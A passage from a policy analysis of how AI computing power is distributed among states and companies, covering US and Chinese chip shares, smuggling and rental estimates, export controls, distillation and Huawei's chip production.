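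The opposing view is that only last year's capability spreads. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to run open-weight models on their own chips and negotiate for access to the rest. Distillation partly supports this view because it needs a stronger model to copy, so it brings followers closer to the frontier without advancing it.

Both sides can accept the same figures because they disagree mainly about whether an old capability is good enough. That depends on whether military advantage comes from reaching an absolute level of capability or from being ahead of a rival, as the contrast between nuclear weapons and battleships suggested. For AI, the answer varies by use.

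Many cyber attacks require only a certain absolute level of capability. The AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, an attacker with ten similar targets has about a two-in-three chance of breaking into at least one, however good the leader's model is. The same may be true of biological weapons. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable model might not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

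Being ahead matters more when a rival can respond. A defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker using last year's model finds them, which leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. Pilz, Heim and Brown give automated financial trading as an example of a contest in which a tiny advantage brings a large reward. Electronic warfare may work the same way, since one side uses software to jam signals and the other uses software to get them through.

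When states need only a fixed level of AI capability, a compute requirement limits how many of them can compete, but only temporarily. Denying chips to a state so that it has a fiftieth of the compute it needs delays it by perhaps one to four years, or less if someone publishes a suitable model. If only being ahead matters, however, the leader and the followers must all keep buying chips, so cheaper AI does not reduce either side's effort.

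How long a lead lasts also affects its value, which the contest model left open. A close rival with a fifth of the leader's chips could match today's capability in about 18 months if the compute required falls threefold a year, 11 months if it falls sixfold and 7 months if it falls 16-fold. A lead that short should be worth less to a government and so justify less spending. But if officials believe a few months could be decisive, a short lead gives them a reason to use the advantage before it disappears. Much depends on how quickly armed forces can put a new capability into service. If that takes two years, the rival may have caught up before the leader has gained anything from being first.

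## Which states and companies hold the computing power

The United States has 70 to 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 5 to 15 per cent, according to public counts. The gap between them is therefore smaller than in the example of a follower with a fiftieth of the leader's chips, but the gap between the United States and almost every other country is larger. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a threefold uncertainty about a rival's computing power amounts to about seven months' uncertainty about when it could catch up, so it matters why estimates of China's share vary so much.

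### Three ways of counting

In October 2026 Epoch AI released an estimate of where AI chips end up, based on customs records and domestic production data (*Geopolitics of AI*). By this estimate, 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks chip sales instead. It starts from the revenue that Nvidia and other suppliers report, then uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among buyers. Each chip counts towards the company that owns it, even if it is in a data centre abroad or rented to another company. On this basis, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025.

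Pilz and colleagues listed about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements and other public sources, and assigned each one to the country where it is located. Their list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's, so a single new entry can noticeably change a country's share of the total.

| Count | How it assigns chips | Period | United States | China |
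|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Country of delivery | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Chip owners | Home country of the owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five largest firms only) | just over 5% |
| AI supercomputers | Location of the system | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |

### Why China's share comes out at 5, 10 or 15 per cent

Smuggling explains much of the difference between the 5 and 10 per cent estimates of China's share. The ownership count leaves out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China obtained 660,000 H100-equivalents this way through 2025, on top of the roughly 1.2 million it bought legally or made itself. Including the smuggled chips raises China's share of the world total to between 8 and 9 per cent.

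Customs records may reveal some of the smuggled chips that sales figures miss. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have less reason to hide the goods on arrival because selling restricted chips is legal in China.

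The difference between 10 and 15 per cent comes largely from how Pilz and colleagues measured speed. They calculated national shares from how fast chips work with 16-bit numbers. Chips in American systems run almost twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, while those in Chinese systems gain much less. Counts in H100-equivalents use the faster 8-bit speed for chips that have one. In that unit, the United States has 850,000 on the same list, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000, which makes China's share about a tenth.

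Estimates of China's share also depend on their date. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the share rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to about 40 per cent in early 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by March 2025. They are unsure whether the peak was real or came from gaps in the data. Epoch AI's ownership data also shows China's share falling, so an estimate from early 2025 should be higher than one from the end of that year.

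China's share changes little whether chips are counted by location or by owner, because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. The American share changes more, because the large American companies often build data centres abroad. China's share in 2025 is roughly 8 to 10 per cent in all three counts when they include smuggled chips and measure speed in the same way.

A scenario for Europe that builds on the AI 2027 forecast puts China at 11.5 per cent of the world's AI capacity measured in gigawatts of electricity, but about 5 per cent measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. The share in gigawatts overstates the computing power China gets from its chips, but it is probably a better measure of the effort China is making.

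### The smuggling estimate

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the market for them inside China. For the first, it added up the quantities alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 141,000, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appears to have about 111,000 fewer in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

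Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. However, many shipments surely went unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had detected around a quarter of the diverted computing power, with a range from a tenth to four-fifths. After allowing for doubtful cases, its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

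Epoch AI made its market-side estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, some handling a few dozen chips a month and others taking single orders for thousands. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and that each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

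Epoch AI's combined median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the total. CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total smuggled through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These figures fit Epoch AI's fairly well, but the three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS and Zakaria started from the CNAS figure.

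Even by the highest estimate, China would have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a little over half of what Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

### Chips that China rents abroad

In all three counts, China's total excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rentals made up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it could use to train frontier models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The second share is larger because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. In April, before it built a new model of supply, ChinaTalk had estimated that rentals made up more than a third of all Chinese computing power. Such a large revision within seven months suggests that the current estimate is also quite uncertain.

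The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a similar proportion. It estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million that it rents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total is about two and a half times the 1.9 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025, partly because it includes rentals and another year of supply.

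A Chinese industry count is lower. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for China in 2026 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), from the market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. The newspaper does not specify whether this refers to 16-bit or 8-bit speed. The forecast equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit and 1.3 million at 8-bit.

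China's access to rented chips has proved insecure. In November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern. The United States then began requiring licenses for large rentals of this kind. In a serious crisis China might lose most of its rented computing power within days, although any models it had already trained on those chips would remain useful.

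### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite photographs provide a check that doesn't depend on sales or customs figures. Huawei began clearing land for a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts a building as operational once it is complete and photographs show its cooling-tower fans turning. The first building opened by June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 the site had 81,000, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion.

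That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The ratio implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, somewhat below Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for the largest site it knows of. Either way, the gap between the two sites is wider than the gap between the total American and Chinese stocks. China probably spreads its chips across more, smaller sites, although its national total could also be lower than the counts suggest. One data centre with a few per cent of China's chips is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

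The Horinger site in China costs about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's site in Indiana. Its computing equipment draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly 50% more than an H100 with its share of switches and other equipment. China thus spends considerably more money and uses considerably more electricity for each unit of computing power, which fits with its share being larger in gigawatts than in computing power.

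These figures are still partly guesswork, because satellite images don't show the chips. Epoch AI infers their number from cooling equipment, company statements and a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese systems as a lower bound, and left China out of its chart of planned clusters through 2030 because it had too little information. Bigger Chinese sites may also exist. The energy company Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, in August 2026. Its planned capacity is 2 gigawatts, but Global Times does not report how much of that is installed.

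### Companies own most of it

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPU chips. All Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the leading American firms, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than China appears to have had from all sources at the start of that year.

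Governments and universities own little by comparison. In Pilz and colleagues' data, their share of computing power fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, and even that may be too high because public bodies publish more about their systems than companies do. The largest known publicly owned machine in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It had 22 per cent of the capacity of xAI's first Colossus, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken it about 330 days.

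Companies that own computing power often rent it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Even direct competitors rent to each other. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and outside customers. The five firms' 71 per cent share therefore measures the computing power they can allocate, only part of which goes into frontier AI.

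Because companies own the chips, a government's access depends mostly on contracts and law. A government that contracts for computing power is one customer among many and may have to wait for capacity. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the Chinese state may have to pay more of the cost if it wants its companies to keep up.

### Owning, hosting and commandeering

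A government can have some hold over a chip because a company from its country owns the chip, because the chip is on its territory, or because its law allows it to take over the chip's use. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) apply the distinction between ownership and territory to the whole AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in that chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither ownership nor territory is enough to give a government control.

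A government can send police into a foreign-owned data centre on its territory or cut off the electricity, but it may find it much harder to use the chips. The foreign operator could lock the system remotely and withdraw its engineers, and the owner's government could block replacement parts. The host government might therefore be unable to run the machines for long, unlike Britain in 1914, which seized two Turkish dreadnoughts that its own navy knew how to operate.

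The owner's government can order its companies to refuse a customer anywhere in the world, but it can't protect a data centre on another state's territory. The United States has the strongest position because its companies own most of the chips and most of those chips are on American soil.

The United States and China also have laws that let the government take priority over private users. The American Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property in an emergency. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that China is building a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centres. This network may make it technically easier for the state to take priority over private users in future.

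If the American government had taken over a tenth of the five firms' chips at the end of 2025, it would have had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 11 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. A tenth of China's chips, including smuggled ones, would have been enough for one. Neither government is known to have tried a takeover on this scale, which would interrupt services that businesses and the public rely on. The counts therefore measure how hard each state could compete, but are weak evidence of how hard it is competing now. This capacity may still worry a rival, which can't tell from outside how quickly commercial data centres would switch to military work.

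### Which other states could host a frontier training run

A cluster of 145,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. The United States, China, Malaysia and Europe as a whole have enough chips on their territory to do this. The United Arab Emirates probably has enough or soon will. South Korea and Japan could reach the threshold with chips they are able to buy. India's public stock is too small, and Russia is far below the threshold.

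In February 2025, Colossus 1 in the United States reached 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a single site to complete the training run within 100 days. China has enough chips overall, but its Horinger site alone would need about 180 days. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still slightly too few to finish in 100 days. China could avoid this limit by linking several sites, with some loss of efficiency.

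Malaysia could host a frontier training run without having much say over whose model was trained. ChinaTalk calculates that sites probably used by Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of this group's computing power, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold. DayOne runs the two largest and gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single technology company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

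The Gulf states have announced more than they have built. The European scenario lists projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. The first 200 megawatts of the Emirati project were due in 2026 and would probably be enough for the run with current chips. American companies are deeply involved in the project, and American licenses determine how many chips arrive. The region is also exposed to war. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

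Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and may have around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 220 megawatts with H100s, so a country with a ninth of Europe's capacity could host one alone. One or two Nordic states may already be able to. France is likely to join them, since in the scenario it has 37 per cent of European capacity by 2031. Countries could easily reach the threshold by pooling their capacity, but a government would then need its neighbours' consent, and often an American cloud company's as well.

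In Asia, Japan was once a leading supercomputing power but now has what Pilz and colleagues call a marginal role in AI supercomputers. As a rich American ally, it could still buy 145,000 chips if it made them a priority. South Korea has projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt planned, and Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 of its newest chips. India has announced projects totalling 5 gigawatts, but its government-subsidised pool held only about 38,000 chips in 2025. Private Indian data centres hold additional chips, and the large announced sites would raise the country's total substantially if developers finish them.

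Russia has had no legal supply of advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2021, the internet company Yandex built three of Russia's best-known AI supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, which have roughly the computing power of 1,200 H100s. Ten times as many chips would still provide less than a tenth of the threshold. Russia could still run open-weight models for its armed forces.

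Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Other states' chips are mostly used for other work or by companies from those two countries, so a state can have enough chips to train frontier models without training any.

### Whether concentration is rising

Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated between early 2024 and late 2025. Epoch AI finds that the five largest American firms increased their share of the world total from 63 to 71 per cent over that period. China's share fell, not counting smuggled chips, and Europe's fell from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025 to about 5 per cent. The largest single data centre has also grown faster than the total. Its capacity has increased about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, while world capacity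 recently grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Large data centres may be starting to spread to more countries. The growth in Johor took less than a year, and the projects announced in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts. In the European scenario, countries outside the United States, China and Europe have about 11 per cent of world capacity, measured in gigawatts, by the end of the decade. China has 15 per cent in 2031 and the United States a little under 70 per cent. Some of the announced sites will never be built, and American or Chinese companies will own or rent much of what is built. More states would then have large data centres on their territory, but not many more could decide how the chips are used.

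As the world's stock of computing power grows, any fixed task also requires a smaller share of it. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs 145,000 H100-equivalents, which was about 0.7 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, the same run will need about a quarter of one per cent by the end of the year. A medium-sized state's share of the stock could therefore fall every year while the state still became able to train a model like Grok 4.

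## What chip export controls on China have shown

China's share of the world's computing power is small partly because the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. China has capable engineers, ample electricity and a government set on leading in AI, so the controls are the closest thing to an experiment on whether a shortage of compute restrains a state. The experiment is messy because Washington kept changing the rules and Chinese companies kept finding ways around them.

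### From chips to rented computing

The restrictions began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from supplying China with its most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In October 2022, the United States restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it to China until the United States restricted that too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, so it was weak for training but good for inference. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises American officials for taking months to act on chips of this kind, despite warnings.

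In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip's processor supplied with data, to its export controls. It blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. But according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying, because it wanted to protect the country's own chip industry.

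Renting remained the easiest way to use chips that Chinese companies could not buy. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on such rentals. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) relays reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and that Zhipu (Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

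### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. When DeepSeek's models startled investors in January 2025, many commentators concluded that China had caught up. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had earlier judged it unrealistic for the United States to expect a lead of more than a year or two (reported in Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S*).

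Other estimates of the gap vary with what they compare and who makes them. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek had presented its model as roughly a match for much newer ones. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index shows it holding fairly steady. In September Mozilla, a software organisation that promotes open models, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

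The Next Web (2026) reports a Stanford University figure that puts the gap between American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent. The figure seems to come from dividing two scores, 1,503 for Anthropic's best model and 1,464 for ByteDance's, on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. These scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That preference rate cannot be converted into a lead in months, and people comparing short answers may miss differences that matter in long or difficult tasks.

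The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading closed models but outperformed GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber attacks a month earlier. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and scored 32 per cent on the browser test, against 24. Chinese open-weight models were improving quickly, even though Kimi K3 never turned a browser flaw into full control.

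The two institutes call these results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from the browser test alone, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the weak result. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against use in cyber attacks, so their answers would contain few good examples to learn from.

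### What a 16-fold advantage should buy

The Institute for Progress has made the best-known attempt to explain why a large chip shortage has delayed Chinese AI so modestly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes its method. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from experiments by DeepSeek, that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that others observe.

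In this calculation, each fourfold difference in compute corresponds to 6.5 months, so 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to that of giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The result depends on how long a lead a given compute advantage produces, and the capability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to Meta's Llama models gives a shorter one. It also depends on whose chips are counted. The United States has about seven times China's share of the chips supplied since 2022, compared with a 16-fold difference between laboratories.

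| Compute advantage | Lead at the Institute for Progress's rate | Lead on the Llama-based scale |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (leading laboratories) | 13 months | 10 months |
| 7-fold (national shares) | 9 months | 7 months |

If the observed gap is seven months, these figures leave zero to six months for distillation to explain. The 16-fold ratio is probably more relevant, since the leading laboratories build the frontier models. However, American laboratories serve far more customers, so their advantage in chips for research and training may be smaller than 16-fold.

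The DeepSeek experiments are weak evidence of how much Chinese companies gain from American models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American companies now try to hide their models' reasoning from customers. A small model also has more to gain from a stronger one than a model already close to the frontier does.

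Even if compute does give a 13-month lead, as estimated, that would not show that distillation alone closed the gap. A follower also benefits from published research, stolen secrets and training exercises that get cheaper after the leader has paid for them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. However, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the observed gap because American companies often keep their best models internal at first. If the true gap is nine months, either borrowing recovers only four months of the lead or compute gives a lead of more than 13 months.

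### How much Chinese companies copy

Distillation became a political issue once American companies began to publish evidence of it. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months. These numbers come from a competitor of the Chinese companies, and they measure how much data the companies collected, not how much the data helped them.

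Several specialists doubt that distillation helped Chinese developers as much as the Institute for Progress believes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a stronger model's answers gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that this is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concludes that the reported distillation campaigns probably had very mixed effects. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would rarely let ByteDance overtake it.

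It is also unclear how much the chip controls contributed to the copying. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* attributes the copying to a shortage of good data at independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whereas laboratories inside Alibaba or Tencent can use data from their parent company's other businesses. If this is the main reason, independent laboratories would keep copying even if they had plenty of chips. But Anthropic's largest accusation, involving 151 million exchanges, is against Alibaba, so a lack of in-house data can't be the whole explanation.

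A better test may be under way. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects some distillers to find ways around them. If distillation was worth six months, the gap should widen considerably as Chinese companies release models trained without it. But the United States tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, so a wider gap would not show which measure caused it.

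### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

China's most ambitious response was to make more of its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

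Memory is the main bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's chips in 2026, half will use a slower kind of memory, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, and the rest will rely on the stockpile or smuggling. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, but from a very low level.

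| Case | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

More memory would only partly close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, because Huawei's chips improve more slowly. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap in computing power of almost 200-fold. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to ninefold, so the total gap is still about 100-fold.

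These projections depend on several guesses, including how much of CXMT's memory Huawei will get and how many memory stacks smugglers will supply. They also assume that China will not make its own EUV machines before 2030, and would be too low if it did. A Chinese prototype exists, but it had not produced working chips when Reuters reported on it, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*. Huawei's projected output in 2028 is somewhat higher relative to Nvidia's, at 3.2 per cent, when measured by how fast the chips can read from memory, which matters more for many inference tasks.

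Software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it returned to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now trying again to move its work to Huawei's chips and software.

### More efficient models and open releases

Chinese developers also learned to get more from the chips they had. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and designed the model to use only a small part of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek compressed the data the model stores about earlier text, which reduces the memory needed to run it. But the company published these methods, so American companies with far more chips can use them too.

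China's chip shortage has been more visible in running models than in training them. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and apologised within days for how slowly it ran. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* connects this with the Chinese habit of publishing models openly. If Moonshot lacks the chips to serve its customers, an American hosting company can serve them instead. RAND argues that export controls affect a country's AI industry as a whole more than they affect any single training run. In a military rivalry, the shortage would mainly limit how many copies of a good model China could run.

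### Whether denial speeds up self-sufficiency

Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the restrictions push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes how laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips could move more work to Huawei's, find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, which would then attract more users. Graylin told the broadcaster DW that the curbs forced Chinese laboratories to become "more creative and efficient."

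Huawei's AI chip output rose from about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026. Because it cannot print smaller circuits, Huawei plans to stack its processors in layers, using bonding machines that export controls mostly do not cover. Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China at the end of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

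But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. The controls probably helped make the third round about as large as the first two combined, but funding was already rising before they began. Chinese laboratories also still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

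The controls can therefore speed up China's chip industry and still leave China with less compute for years. On Epoch AI's figures, China will lose more compute from the controls than it gains from faster domestic chipmaking until at least 2030. Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 suggests that it accepts this loss for independence. This reluctance also suggests that lifting the controls would not restore China's old dependence on Nvidia, since Chinese officials now know that Washington can cut off the supply.

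### Other causes of the gap

Chinese companies have less money as well as fewer chips than American ones. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that limited capital holds back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on chips as American companies do. At the Institute for Progress's rate, the higher price would set China back about two months and the lower spending 6.5 months. Some of the lower spending may itself result from the controls, since they prevent Chinese companies from buying some chips. Still, much of the American lead might exist without any controls.

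Because China has still had access to some smuggled and rented chips, export controls have caused only a partial shortage. A complete cutoff would presumably hurt more. Enforcement seems to matter. After Malaysia, under the threat of American restrictions, began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls began, and investment in AI then rose almost everywhere, so comparing China before and after October 2022 reveals little about what the controls did. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The rivalry also began before the controls. China announced a national plan for AI in 2017, and the United States was already restricting chipmaking machines by 2019.

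### Effort, haste and coercion under scarcity

There is no sign that scarcity reduced China's effort. The state put more money into chips, Huawei expanded, and companies bought what they could. In 2026 they acquired more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. The cards were designed for games and design work and fell just within the export limits. This lack of restraint is consistent with the contest model, in which a 60 per cent higher compute price for one side lowers total spending by only about 5 per cent and leaves both sides spending equal amounts. The fourfold difference in spending on chips must therefore have other causes, such as the much lower revenue of Chinese AI companies. The controls mainly reduced how much compute China gets for its money, because older factories, smugglers and foreign companies that rent out compute all supply it at a higher price or in smaller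 quantities.

The evidence is mixed, but little of it suggests that chip scarcity makes developers more careful. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories short of chips and data copied Claude "just to be fast." Moonshot released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks in the government tests. Commercial pressure may explain both cases just as well as national rivalry does. DeepSeek and Zhipu have reportedly delayed models because of chip shortages, but companies waiting for chips do not necessarily use the time for safety tests.

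A larger lead could in principle let the United States be more cautious. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American ones slowed down or delayed releases, so the lead might survive. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly distinguishes abilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States. Only the first kind would keep growing at the old rate if American companies slowed down.

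The US lead over China has not clearly calmed American policymakers. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts." Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian argues that fear of China persists whatever the tests show, because people also count its factories, electricity and ambitions as evidence that it is catching up. If so, denying China more chips would not by itself make American policymakers willing to slow down.

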